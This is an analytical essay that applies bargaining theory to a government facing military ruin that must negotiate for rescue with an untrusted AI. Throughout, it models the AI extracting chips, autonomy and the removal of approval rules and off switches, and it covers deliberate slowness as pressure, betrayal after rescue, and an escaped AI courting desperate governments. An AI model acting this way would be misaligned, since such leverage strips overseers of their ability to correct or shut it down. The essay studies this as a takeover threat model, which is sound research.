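# Bargaining leverage of an AI system over a principal whose alternative is ruin

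## The argument that a desperate principal would hand control to an AI

A government, an army or a company facing ruin may turn for help to an AI system it does not trust. Bargaining theory, which studies how parties divide what they gain by cooperating, gives some reason to expect the AI to do very well out of such a deal, because the side that would lose more by walking away tends to get the worse terms. This becomes a safety concern if the AI receives computing power, autonomy and freedom from oversight in return for its help, because people would then be less able to correct it or switch it off.

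Suppose a government is losing a war and its generals expect enemy troops in the capital within three weeks. The government has an AI system that plans, breaks codes and steers drones well enough that it could probably hold the front. Nobody can verify the system's goals. Its developers trained it to be loyal and it has behaved loyally so far, but a system with different goals and some foresight would have behaved the same way. So the government runs it on few chips, requires an officer to approve each action, and keeps a switch that cuts the power. Now every war plan from the system comes with a list of restrictions that the government would have to lift to get a better plan.

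The government is the principal, meaning the party that asks for help and has something to give in return. Ruin is the outcome it expects without rescue, which here is conquest. The AI is untrusted in the sense that its goals may differ from the government's and nobody can check whether they do.

### The vocabulary of a bargain

Suppose that if the country survives, the government and the AI can split 100 points between them in any way they like. The points represent control over what happens next, including budgets, chips and what the AI does. If the two sides fail to agree, the country falls. The ministers keep their lives and some money abroad, which is worth 5 points to them. The AI passes to the conqueror, who has some use for it, so it gets 15. These payoffs, 5 for the government and 15 for the AI, are called the disagreement point.

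Without a deal, the government would get 5 points and the AI 15, for a total of 20. A deal would raise the total to 100, so the surplus, the amount they gain together by agreeing, is 80. Neither side would accept less than it would get without a deal, and this minimum is called its reservation value. The government could therefore end up with anything from 5 to 85 points.

Bargaining power is whatever determines where in that range the deal falls, such as patience or the right to make the last offer. If the two sides have equal power and split the surplus evenly, each gets its disagreement payoff plus 40, or 45 for the government and 55 for the AI. If the AI has all the power, the government gets only its disagreement payoff of 5 and the AI gets 95.

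If a friendly neighbour offers the cabinet asylum and recognition as a government in exile, worth 20 points, the government gains an outside option, an alternative that a party can choose by leaving the negotiation. *PieArena* (2026), a study that ranks AI agents on realistic negotiations, defines a party's "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA, as the highest value among that party's outside options. With asylum available, the government will refuse anything below 20, so the most the AI can get drops from 95 to 80, even though the neighbour has sent no soldiers.

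A year earlier, the same government held perhaps 90 points and would have rejected an offer of 45 outright. That earlier position does not count in bargaining theory, because a bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if talks fail. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, bases a model of human–AI relations on the gap between that payoff and what a party used to have.

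The points oversimplify the bargain by treating control as divisible into small equal amounts, like money, and by putting the government's interests and the AI's on one scale. An off switch mostly either works or does not, so it is hard to offer part of one.

### The six premises

The argument that a desperate principal would hand over control goes like this.

1. Without rescue, the principal gets almost nothing. The 5 points above assume total defeat. Some governments surrender on terms, though, and some bankrupt firms carry on under new owners. How close to nothing does ruin really come?

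2. It would therefore accept almost any terms. This needs ruin to be worse than nearly every deal the AI might propose. A cabinet could well prefer a human conqueror, whose wishes it roughly understands, to an AI whose wishes it does not. There is also the matter of who "it" is, since the ministers who sign may face the gallows while most of the population would live through an occupation. What are the worst terms a principal in this position would take?

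3. The AI can get terms near that limit. It is easy to slide from "would accept" to "will have to accept". A person with no water would pay nearly everything for a bottle, and yet bottles are cheap. What decides how the two sides divide the surplus, and does desperation on one side push the division all the way to the edge?

4. The AI can withhold its help and has no close substitute. The government owns the machines, and it might have a second AI, or a second copy of the same one. The AI for its part may have a good deal to lose if the enemy wipes the data centre. Can it afford to refuse, and can anyone undercut it?

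5. The AI wants control rather than money. Control means the ability to decide what the AI and the resources it uses do, including the ability to correct it or shut it down. Why would an AI ask for this, when the government could hand over other things at less risk?

6. Control, once given, strengthens the AI's next demand. If the government lifts the approval rule this week, the AI may be in a better position to ask for more chips next week. How fast does this go, does it level off, and can the government take anything back once the war is over?

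The full conclusion requires all six premises. If the AI could demand any price but wanted only money, the government would come out of the war poor but still able to switch the AI off. If the AI wanted control, but having some did not help it get more, the government would lose a fixed amount of control once. In the full conclusion, which is the outcome that worries people, a principal gives up control over an AI through a series of decisions that each looked better than ruin when it was made, and no one has to be foolish or disloyal for this to happen.

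### What an AI must be like for bargaining theory to apply

Talk of an AI that "demands" or "refuses" can suggest a mind with feelings about the matter. The theory needs much less.

The AI has to act as if it has goals. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article by Salib and Goldstein about keeping the peace between humans and AI, counts a system as having goals if its actions tend to bring about some states of the world rather than others. Salib and Goldstein don't claim that such a system is conscious or feels anything. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI at the nonprofit Redwood Research, similarly argues in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that an AI need only act as though it could make a deal.

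The AI must also be able to affect the principal's payoff, as it clearly can in the war case, and the principal must have something to offer it. Transformer gives a practical definition, on which an AI "wants" whatever would meaningfully change its behaviour if it got it. This replaces a question about the AI's inner life with one that people can test. For example, the government could suspend the approval rule for a day and see whether the war plans improve.

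Unfortunately that particular test proves little. An officer who approves every action slows the work down, so a perfectly loyal system would also produce better results without one. In the war case the things the AI might want as payment are largely the things it would need to do the job, and the government cannot easily tell a price from a technical requirement. (If the payment were money, this problem would mostly go away.)

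The parties don't have to negotiate explicitly, either. For Mohseni, it is enough that one party's actions affect the other. For example, the AI might never state a demand, but the officers might notice that the front holds on days when they check less and gives way on days when they check more. If they then check less, the government has given up some oversight in exchange for rescue.

The AI's strength also matters. Salib and Goldstein sort systems into three bands of power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system whatever its goals, so they can switch it off and don't need to bargain for its cooperation. A high-power system could overpower humanity and may need nothing from it. Bargaining makes sense in the wide middle band, where an AI has some chance of getting its way by force but runs a real risk in trying. The AI in the war case must also fall in this band, since it has to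 be able to turn back an army but unable to take the country without the principal's consent.

It is less clear who the other party is. Transformer raises the problem that a deal with one running instance of a model may not bind the rest. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. If that is wrong, the government faces many sellers of the same help and has a far better bargaining position.

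### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument comes from political science. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should nearly always be a peaceful split that both prefer. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the prize, to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40%. Goldstein, drawing largely on the political scientist James Fearon, argues that wars happen when the sides disagree about who would win, or when one cannot trust the other to keep the deal.

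In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies this model to humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power, and argues that both kinds of breakdown are unusually likely between them. Existing tests measure AI capabilities poorly, and there are no earlier conflicts from which to judge the odds. AI systems also keep getting stronger, which gives humans a reason to doubt that an AI would stick to today's terms. The risk is greater because the two sides share few reference points for limiting a war. Human enemies can spare each other's cities or civilians, but an AI may have neither.

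The part of Goldstein's paper most directly relevant to the war case is about bargains that change the bargainers' strength. Countries find it hard to divide a strategic height such as the Golan, because whoever holds it is stronger in the next dispute. Goldstein argues that off switches pose the same problem, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker. By the same logic, an AI that gets rid of one becomes stronger. An AI's right to improve itself works the same way, since any compromise that allows a little self-improvement also shifts a little power to the AI.

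This is close to the sixth premise, but Goldstein uses it to explain why humans and AI might fail to agree and end up fighting. For the argument from ruin to work, the principal must see the same danger and sign anyway because the enemy is three weeks away. Also, in Goldstein's model the AI can hurt the human side only by going to war with it, which would also hurt the AI. In the war case the enemy does the harm, so the AI can put pressure on the principal just by being slow.

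Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein ask what the law could do about such conflicts. Under current law an AI system is property, and its owner may alter or delete it at will. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's can therefore expect to lose everything, and has good reason to attack first. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma with illustrative payoffs. If humans and AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a third of what it would have got in peace.

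Salib and Goldstein propose to change these payoffs by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Humans could then trade computing power for, for example, a cure for a deadly disease, and after many such trades peace would become worth more than victory. They think a right not to be shut down would do less on its own, partly because humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI systems grew more capable.

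Salib and Goldstein's proposal seems to offer little help to a government that needs rescue, since it works for small, repeated trades and a rescue is a single enormous one. They say that a contract could not secure a promise by humans and AI not to destroy or disempower each other, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. A wartime rescue looks much more like that promise than like an ordinary sale. If the AI saves the country and then keeps the army's command systems, no court will get them back. The AI also faces a risk, because a government that has promised it freedom can cut its power the day after the victory.

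More recent work on deals with misaligned AIs, the subject of Transformer's article, looks at developers who might pay an AI in money or computing power to reveal that it has been scheming. These developers are not desperate, and they can retrain or delete the AI if talks fail. Formal models have also moved beyond the choice between war and peace. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned superintelligence that chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them, under assumptions that progressively weaken the humans' position. Humans still keep some leverage because they can threaten to produce only what they need to subsist. That threat makes theft unprofitable, so a patient AI pays them in advance instead. A government with three weeks left has no obvious threat of that kind, because it needs the AI's output rather than the reverse.

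The nearest study to the war case is probably Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They suggest that civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a clash between great powers could push the people fighting them to deploy AI systems that are misaligned or hard to control. They add that in fragile states worn down by a long war, AI may take over intelligence, coordination and decision-making because the humans who did this work are gone. They call this the most speculative part of their paper and do not try to quantify it. They also think the effect could reverse if AI supports human decisions rather than replacing them and oversight stays in place.

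In their account, the AI ends up with more power because people are short of time and staff, and it never has to bargain or hold out for anything. So even if a government at war did hand over control, that alone would not show that the AI had used leverage to get it.

Mohseni observes that earlier work on bargaining between humans and AI has mostly been about whether the two will fight. Few researchers have separately studied the case of a principal who faces ruin from another source and must bargain for rescue with an AI it cannot verify. The six premises combine ideas that were developed for other purposes.

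## The worst terms a principal facing ruin would accept

The 95-point limit for the AI in the war example assumed that the AI would do its part. A government that cannot verify the AI's goals must also allow for the chance that the AI takes the extra chips and freedom and then turns on the government. How much this changes the limit depends mainly on whether the government thinks being betrayed would be worse than losing the war.

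### The acceptance rule

Let V be the value to the principal of surviving with full control, and let k be the share of control that it gives up in return for help. If the AI rescues the principal and keeps its word, the principal has (1 − k)V left. Call the chance of this s. Otherwise the AI betrays the principal, who then gets B. Without a deal the principal gets r, its reservation value. If it goes by the average result, it should accept a deal when

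s(1 − k)V + (1 − s)B ≥ r

Solving for k gives the largest share of control that the principal would give up:

k = 1 − [r − (1 − s)B] / (sV)

Suppose survival with full control is worth 100 to the government, having no deal is worth 2, and the AI has a 60% chance of both rescuing the government and keeping its word.

Suppose first that betrayal is about as bad as ruin, so B = 0. The deal is then worth 60(1 − k) to the government, which exceeds 2 as long as k is below about 97%. The government would therefore give up almost everything, like the desperate principal in the original argument.

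Now suppose betrayal is much worse than ruin, say B = −100, while the government's military position and the AI's reliability stay the same. A 40% chance of losing 100 points lowers the government's average payoff by 40 points. To match the 2 points the government gets from having no deal, 60(1 − k) must be at least 42, so the government would give up at most 30% of control.

Finally, suppose the enemy offers surrender terms worth 30, perhaps with local self-government and no reprisals. If B = 0, the limit falls to 50%. If B = −100, no deal is possible, because even free help from the AI would be worth only 60 − 40 = 20.

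| | No deal is worth 2 | Surrender terms are worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Betrayal about as bad as ruin (B = 0) | Gives up at most 97% of control | Gives up at most 50% |
| Betrayal much worse than ruin (B = −100) | Gives up at most 30% | Refuses any deal |

These are limits, and whether the AI could get terms close to them depends on how the two sides divide the gains from rescue.

The AI's reliability matters much more when betrayal would be far worse than ruin. With B = 0 and r = 2, a government would give up 80% of control to an AI with a 10% chance of saving it and keeping its word. With B = −100, it would refuse free help from an AI with a 50% chance, because the average result would be zero, which is less than the 2 it gets from ruin. A principal therefore has much more reason to pay for better ways of checking an AI's goals if it fears betrayal than if it sees betrayal as just another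 way to lose.

The rule also treats s as fixed, which is probably wrong, because an AI with more control can betray the government more easily. Suppose s falls steadily from 60% when the government gives up nothing to 30% when it gives up everything. With r = 2, the limit for B = 0 falls only from 97% to 94%, but the limit for B = −100 drops from 30% to about 16%. More control could instead improve the odds of rescue if the AI needs the chips and the freedom to win the war.

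Another simplification is that everything other than a successful rescue counts as betrayal. An honest AI might still lose the war. If half of the 40% are honest failures, worth 2 each, and the other half are betrayals, worth −100 each, the average bad result is −49 and the limit rises to 64%. Some betrayals could also be fairly mild. An AI that kept the army's command systems after the war might still leave people fed and mostly undisturbed. If the government valued that outcome at 5 or more, it would accept losing all its control, because the chance of a mild betrayal would by itself be worth at least as much as having no deal.

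### When ruin is only likely

The original argument treats ruin as certain, but generals who expect enemy troops in the capital within three weeks can be wrong. Suppose the government has a one-in-five chance of holding out alone, which is worth 100, and defeat is worth 2. Having no deal is then worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 2 = 21.6. If B = −100, free help from the AI is worth only 20, so the government should refuse it and fight on, as it should whenever its chance of surviving alone is above about 18%. If B = 0, the government would still give up as much as 64% of control in exchange for help.

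A moderate chance of surviving without the AI does a lot to protect a principal who fears the AI from bad terms, and less to protect one who doesn't. It also matters who estimates that chance, because a government that gets its intelligence from the AI might believe its position is worse than it is. An AI could also actually make ruin more likely.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a scenario in which military leaders estimate that deploying more autonomous weapons would bring a 10% chance of losing control over superhuman AI, while holding back would bring a 99% chance of losing a war. The paper argues that rational leaders might accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a nearly certain defeat, because people fighting a war often see it as a struggle for existence.

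Whether that is rational depends on how bad extinction is. Suppose defeat is worth 2 and the autonomous weapons would certainly win the war if they stayed under control. Using them is then worth 90 + 0.1B, where B is the value of extinction, and holding back is worth about 3. The leaders should use the weapons unless B is below about −870, which would make losing control nearly nine times as bad as victory is good. A leader who cares about the rest of humanity could easily put extinction below that, but one who cares only about citizens whom the enemy is about to kill anyway might not.

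### Defeat compared with losing control to an AI

A principal facing ruin would accept almost any terms only if it considered losing control to the AI no worse than defeat. There is reason to doubt that governments would see it this way. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could help enforce international agreements, models states that can either cooperate or race to build advanced AI. The model assumes that disempowerment by a rival state is as bad as disempowerment by a misaligned AI. The study calls this assumption unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI.

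In that model, correcting the assumption can make racing more tempting, because a state that races might lose to its rival, and losing hurts less if conquest is bearable. In the war example, the same correction has the opposite effect. The government is conquered if it refuses the AI, so a more bearable conquest makes refusing more bearable too.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, allows losing to a rival and losing control of superintelligence to have different payoffs. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and losing safely to the rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, C, can be greater than 1.

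When W = 1, the loser gets nothing, which is close to the ruin in the war example. When W = 0.7, the loser keeps 0.3, which is proportionally the same as surrender terms worth 30 out of 100. Roussel and colleagues find that as W falls, a smaller C is enough to make pausing rational. As in the acceptance rule, people take fewer risks with AI when losing to other humans leaves them with something.

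The model also includes a range of cases in which the leading state pauses and the trailing state races anyway. The leader is likely to win even if it is careful, so it has less reason to risk catastrophe. The trailing state races for its small chance of overtaking the leader, but only if it thinks the harm from uncontrolled AI, C, would be fairly low. If C is high enough, the trailing state pauses too. The exact thresholds depend on the 15% figure, which comes from surveys of researchers who disagree widely.

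Governments' beliefs about C therefore matter more than its true value. Roussel and colleagues take recent expert statements and polls as signs that people increasingly fear uncontrolled AI. In one poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The respondents gave that answer in peacetime, so the poll is weak evidence of what they would accept from a government that was losing a war.

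Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to expect the riskier ranking. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which held that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who reasoned this way might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control over AI rather than fall behind a rival. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it. A government with ordinary preferences could then accept terrible terms because it did not believe the worst outcome would happen.

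War could also make people more careful. Kempkey and colleagues point out that their account of wartime pressure to deploy misaligned AI assumes that the people fighting see misalignment as less serious than defeat, and they think this assumption could be false. An army that depends on its equipment may prefer a slower, more predictable system, because an error in battle can be politically or militarily disastrous. This seems most plausible while the army still has working alternatives, since a commander who will lose next week with the predictable system has less reason to insist on it.

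None of this settles how a government would rank the two outcomes, and different governments would probably rank them differently. The claim that a principal facing ruin would accept almost any terms is therefore too strong in general, though it fits a principal who is certain of total defeat and thinks the AI could do nothing worse.

### A leader's ruin and the country's

The person who bargains for a country may face ruin even when the country doesn't. Suppose the enemy has promised to hang the president but would treat the population tolerably. For the president, no deal is worth 2, and betrayal by the AI is no worse because the president dies either way. For the population, occupation is worth 30 and betrayal by an uncontrollable AI is worth −100. In the table above, the president is in the top left corner and the population is in the bottom right. The president would give up as much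 as 97% of control for the AI's help, while the population would refuse that help even if the AI demanded nothing in return.

Political scientists call a related problem gambling for resurrection. Downs and Rocke (1994) first formalized the idea in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. They studied how citizens can get a chief executive to act as they would wish, which is especially hard in foreign interventions because the executive knows far more about the situation than the citizens do.

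Citizens can threaten to remove a leader who loses a war, which may discourage leaders from starting foolish ones. But once a war is going badly, the same threat can encourage a leader to escalate. The leader will lose office whether they stop now or escalate and fail, but escalation might still turn the war around. The extra deaths fall on other people, so the leader has little left to lose by trying. A bargain with an untrusted AI could look like one more such escalation, with a better chance of success and a far larger downside for everyone else.

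The evidence for gambling of this kind is real but mixed. The chance of losing office does not on its own explain why leaders kept fighting the First World War for four years, and what they expected to happen to them afterwards seems to matter too. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans test a model in which leaders concede more readily if the outcome has little effect on their hold on office and if losing office brings milder punishment. But wars that end in defeat tend to be shorter when the losing government replaces its foreign minister, which suggests that leaders can sometimes blame someone else and accept defeat instead of gambling. A leader who inherited the war can avoid blame more easily still. All this evidence is about when leaders stop fighting, so applying it to a bargain with an AI is an extrapolation.

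A laboratory experiment comes a little closer to AI, though not to war. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices built up a risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of ending it.

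The setback could hit only a player who won or tied. A player who was far behind therefore had little to fear from choosing Unsafe, much like a leader whom the enemy will hang anyway. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the evidence is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether players took fewer risks at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and whether cautious people played more safely, and they found neither effect. They looked at race position only afterwards. Among pairs who had both just played Safe, being behind predicted Unsafe choices at p = 0.048 in one analysis and p = 0.113 in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly reversed. The opponent's last move predicted players' choices much better than race position did.

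Companies have a version of the same gap that doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a company is about to go bankrupt, its shares are already nearly worthless, so for the shareholders B really is about 0, however much damage a misaligned AI might do to customers or strangers. Creditors would recover something in bankruptcy, so they have a higher r and a reason to object.

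A leader who loves power could also refuse terms that the country would accept. A president who keeps 3% of control is little more than a figurehead, and some leaders would rather risk death than accept that role. Citizens who mostly want to survive might care less about who gives the orders. The danger that a leader will accept terms the country would reject is greatest with leaders who care about their own survival, expect to lose it, and can sign without anyone else's approval.

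### Surrender terms and human aid as limits on the price

The two most obvious sources of a tolerable fallback are the enemy and the principal's human allies.

An enemy can give the government an alternative to ruin by offering bearable terms of surrender. In the illustration, terms worth 30 cut the most the government would give up from 97% to 50%, or ended the deal. An enemy who insists on total destruction pushes the government towards the AI. Even a winning army might therefore have a selfish reason for mercy, because an AI that escapes the losing side's control could threaten the winners too. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, uncontrolled superintelligence harms both rivals, whichever built it.

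The enemy's terms have to be credible, but it faces a commitment problem because nothing may stop it from breaking its promises once the government has disarmed. If the government thinks there is an even chance that the enemy will keep to terms worth 30, and that it will otherwise suffer a defeat worth 2, surrender is worth only 16. A government that fears betrayal by the AI would then give up to about 7% of control, but would refuse any deal with the AI if it fully trusted the enemy. If B = 0, the same doubt about the enemy raises the limit from 50% to 73%. Outside guarantors, such as neutral states with troops on the ground, could make the enemy's promises more credible.

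Terms for the country may not persuade a president who expects to be hanged, but asylum or an amnesty might, and the enemy gives up very little by offering either. If exile is worth 20 to the president and betrayal is worth 0, the most control the president would sign away falls from 97% to 67%. That is still a lot, but the offer also makes it easier for the president to listen to a cabinet or parliament that wants to surrender.

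Leniency is risky too, because if an enemy softens its demands whenever a losing government threatens to free its AI, governments will learn to make the threat, and some may have to take a few steps towards carrying it out before anyone believes them.

Aid from human allies helps by improving the government's chances without the AI, even if it isn't enough to ensure victory. In the earlier example, a one-in-five chance of survival with an ally's troops was enough for the government to refuse an AI it feared. But the aid has to arrive within the three weeks, and allies may ask for a lot in return, as rescuers of states and firms often have. Large demands make surviving with their help worth less to the government, which leaves the AI more room to bargain.

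These remedies must also reach the most desperate principals, who may have the fewest allies. Rendall and colleagues cite researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaped superintelligence could send copies of its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. An AI that could choose its principal this way could seek out a government whose leaders expected to be executed, and would not need to persuade one with good allies and tolerable enemies.

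## How the gains from rescue are divided

A government that would give up 97% of control to avoid conquest may have to give up much less. In the war example, both sides gain from any deal that leaves the government with between 5 and 85 of the 100 points. Both do badly if talks fail, so it isn't obvious that the government must be the one to concede. The standard models of this problem leave out betrayal, so we assume for now that the AI would keep any bargain it made.

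### Nash's even split

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing such a surplus. The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs. Nash derived it from four conditions, which *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) summarizes. The two sides should not pass up a deal that both would prefer. Swapping their names, changing the units in which each measures its payoff, or removing deals they would not have chosen anyway should not affect the outcome.

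Suppose ruin would leave both sides with nothing, and each side values every percentage point of control equally. If the government keeps a share x, the product of the two sides' gains is x(1 − x). An even split gives the largest product, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so each side gets half. A split of 90 to 10 gives only 0.09. The government's willingness to accept 1% rather than fall doesn't reduce its share, because the AI would also accept 1% rather than get nothing.

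A worse ruin does reduce the government's share. With the war example's disagreement payoffs, 5 for the government and 15 for the AI, the Nash solution gives the government 45 points. If the government's disagreement payoff drops to 0, it gets 42.5. It loses half a point for every point by which ruin gets worse. The loss could be large if defeat meant a massacre, because surviving with no control might then be far better than ruin. If ruin is worth −85 or less on the same scale, the Nash solution gives all the control to the AI.

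The government may also care more about its first few points of control, which might be enough to feed people and keep the courts open, than about its last few. Suppose again that ruin leaves both sides with nothing, but the government values a share x at √x, so a quarter of control is worth half as much to it as full control. The product is now √x(1 − x), which is largest when 1 − x = 2x, so the government gets one third of control and the AI gets two thirds.

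Economists would call this government risk-averse, because it would rather have half of control for certain than toss a coin for all or nothing. Rasmusen points out that Nash's bargain doesn't involve any risk, and that the result comes from each extra point of control being worth less than the one before. A more extreme version gets close to the argument from ruin. If the government values a share x of control at x to the power of 0.1, half of control is worth 93% as much as all of it, and the Nash solution leaves the government with only about 9%. So a government that cares about little besides survival does much worse than one that faces the same ruin but badly wants to keep its powers.

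### How an advancing enemy affects the split

Nash's rule leaves out how the talks proceed. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, treated them as a series of offers. One side proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes a counteroffer in the next round. The number of rounds is unlimited, but a deal loses value with time. A number δ between 0 and 1 measures each side's patience. If δ is 0.9, a deal in the next round is worth 90% as much as the same deal now.

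Suppose the AI proposes first. It has to offer the government as much as the government could get by refusing and making its own proposal a round later, and it has no reason to offer more. Let a be the AI's share when the AI proposes, and let g be the government's share when the government proposes. If δP is the government's patience and δA is the AI's, then

a = 1 − δP × g

g = 1 − δA × a

and combining these gives

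a = (1 − δP) / (1 − δAδP)

Rubinstein proved that this is the only possible outcome if neither side believes threats that the other would not want to carry out.

| Government's patience (δP) | AI's patience (δA) | AI's share | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 9% | 91% |

When both sides have a δ of 0.9, the AI gets slightly more than half only because it proposes first. If the government proposed first, the AI would get 47%. When the AI is much more patient, the order hardly matters, and the AI would get 91% even if it went second.

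The formula does not include the government's reservation value. Ruin affects the division only through the value lost by waiting, and an advancing enemy makes that loss large. If a round takes a day and rescue loses 10% of its value to the government each day, only 11% is left after three weeks, which roughly fits what the generals expect. An AI with a δ of 0.99 would still have 81% left. It might be this patient because it doesn't care much when it gets its chips, or because it expects the conqueror to keep it running.

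If offers follow each other quickly, the split depends only on how fast each side loses value by waiting. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, show that the AI's share then approaches the government's rate of loss divided by the sum of the two rates. If the government loses value ten times as fast as the AI, the AI gets 10/11, or about 91%. Anything that slows the enemy therefore improves the government's terms, even if the government still expects to lose without the AI. If an ally's troops slowed the advance so that rescue lost 3% of its value a day instead of 10%, the AI's share in the table's first row would drop from 92% to 76%.

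The government also accepts the AI's opening offer in this model, because it can infer that holding out would not get it a better deal. An outside observer would see a quick agreement on very one-sided terms, without an ultimatum or a standoff.

The outcome can be more extreme if each side loses a fixed amount, rather than a fixed percentage, with each round of delay. Rubinstein showed that the side that loses less per round then gets everything if it proposes first. Suppose the government loses 3 points for each day of delay and the AI loses 2. The AI gets all 100 points if it proposes first and 98 if the government does. If both sides lose the same amount per round, many splits are possible, and when that amount is small, some of them involve refusals and delay. A tiny difference in losses probably would not decide so much in a real negotiation, where neither side knows exactly how much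 the other loses by waiting. Still, both versions of the model support the third premise when the government is in a hurry and the AI isn't.

### If the AI would lose its chance too

The AI's payment has to come from the country it is supposed to save, so if the enemy captures a power station, the government loses the station and the AI loses the chips the station could have run. Delay would then reduce both sides' gains at about the same rate, as in the middle row of the table, where the AI gets 53%.

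The front could also collapse suddenly. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compare bargainers who settle because they are impatient with those who settle because talks might break down. Suppose neither side minds waiting, but each refusal, whether by the AI or the government, carries the same small chance that the enemy breaks through before the next offer. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides on economic theory, shows that when each side values every point equally, its share approaches its breakdown payoff plus half of the surplus as the chance of a breakthrough after each refusal gets smaller. In the war example, this gives the government 45 points and the AI 55, the same as the Nash solution.

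A real war would probably involve both kinds of pressure, and the survey by Binmore and colleagues includes a way to combine them. Suppose each day of delay makes a deal worth 10% less to the government and 1% less to the AI. With no other pressure, the AI gets about 91% of the gains. If there is also a 5% chance each day that the front collapses and leaves both with nothing, the AI's share falls to about 71%, and at a 20% daily chance it falls to about 59%. The government gets better terms when the front is more fragile because the AI then has a reason to hurry as well.

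This works only if the AI would lose a lot in a collapse. An AI that the conqueror would keep running has less to lose from a breakthrough and could take its time.

Hard bargaining can cause talks to fail. In Rasmusen's own model, each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher brings a larger share if talks succeed but makes failure more likely. The side with the larger share has more to lose from failure, so it has less reason to push for more. As a result, two similar bargainers end up with equal shares. In the simplest example, they are also tough enough that talks fail half the time, though failure is rare in other versions. So a government and an AI could fail to agree, and the country could fall, even though both wanted a deal.

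### When an alternative affects the price

The neighbour's offer of asylum, worth 20 points to the government, lowers the most the AI could get, but it may not change the deal. If the government expects 45 points from the AI, it has no reason to leave for 20. The AI knows this and can ignore any threat to go into exile.

Economists call this the outside option principle. An alternative affects the deal only if the party would take it over what it expects from the talks. If the neighbour offered protection worth 60 points, the government would leave unless the AI matched that offer, which would give the government 60 and the AI 40. If the neighbour withdrew its original offer of asylum, the government would still get 45, so a bad outside option does not by itself reduce a party's share.

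The older approach treats the outside option as the disagreement payoff and divides the remaining surplus evenly. With asylum worth 20, the government gets 20 plus half of the remaining 65 points, or 52.5. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested both predictions by having people bargain with outside options, and the outside option principle did well against the older approach. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2015), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, found something similar for informal agreements between people who are honest but somewhat tempted to cheat. The best of their four models was a version of "deal-me-out", in which a party gets the value of its outside option only if that is more than an equal share.

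Ruin is different because the government doesn't choose it. Osborne shows that a better breakdown payoff always increases a party's share, even if the payoff is much lower than what the party expects from a deal. The effect of asylum worth 20 points therefore depends on when the ministers can take it up. If they must leave the talks and cross the border now to get it, their share stays at 45. If the neighbour would also take them in after a sudden collapse, their breakdown payoff rises from 5 to 20 and their share rises to 52.5.

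An outside option helps the government most when its share would otherwise be small. In the first row of the table, the AI takes 92% because the government can't wait. If the enemy then offers surrender terms worth 30 and the government believes them, the AI has to raise its offer from 8 to 30 to keep the government from accepting them. That cuts the AI's share from 92% to 70%. The same terms would make no difference to a government that was already getting 45.

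### A single final offer

The AI does best if it can make the government a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A government that cares only about its payoff then accepts anything better than conquest, so the AI can get almost 95 points, compared with 55 in the even split. The disagreement payoffs are the same in both cases, so the gain of almost 40 points comes entirely from the right to make the only offer.

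Osborne shows that this advantage is fragile. Suppose the government can refuse the AI's offer and make one counteroffer, after which the talks end. If delay is harmless, the government gets the whole surplus, because the AI would accept anything slightly better than its disagreement payoff. If delay is harmful, the AI gets some of the surplus, because the government will accept a smaller share to avoid waiting.

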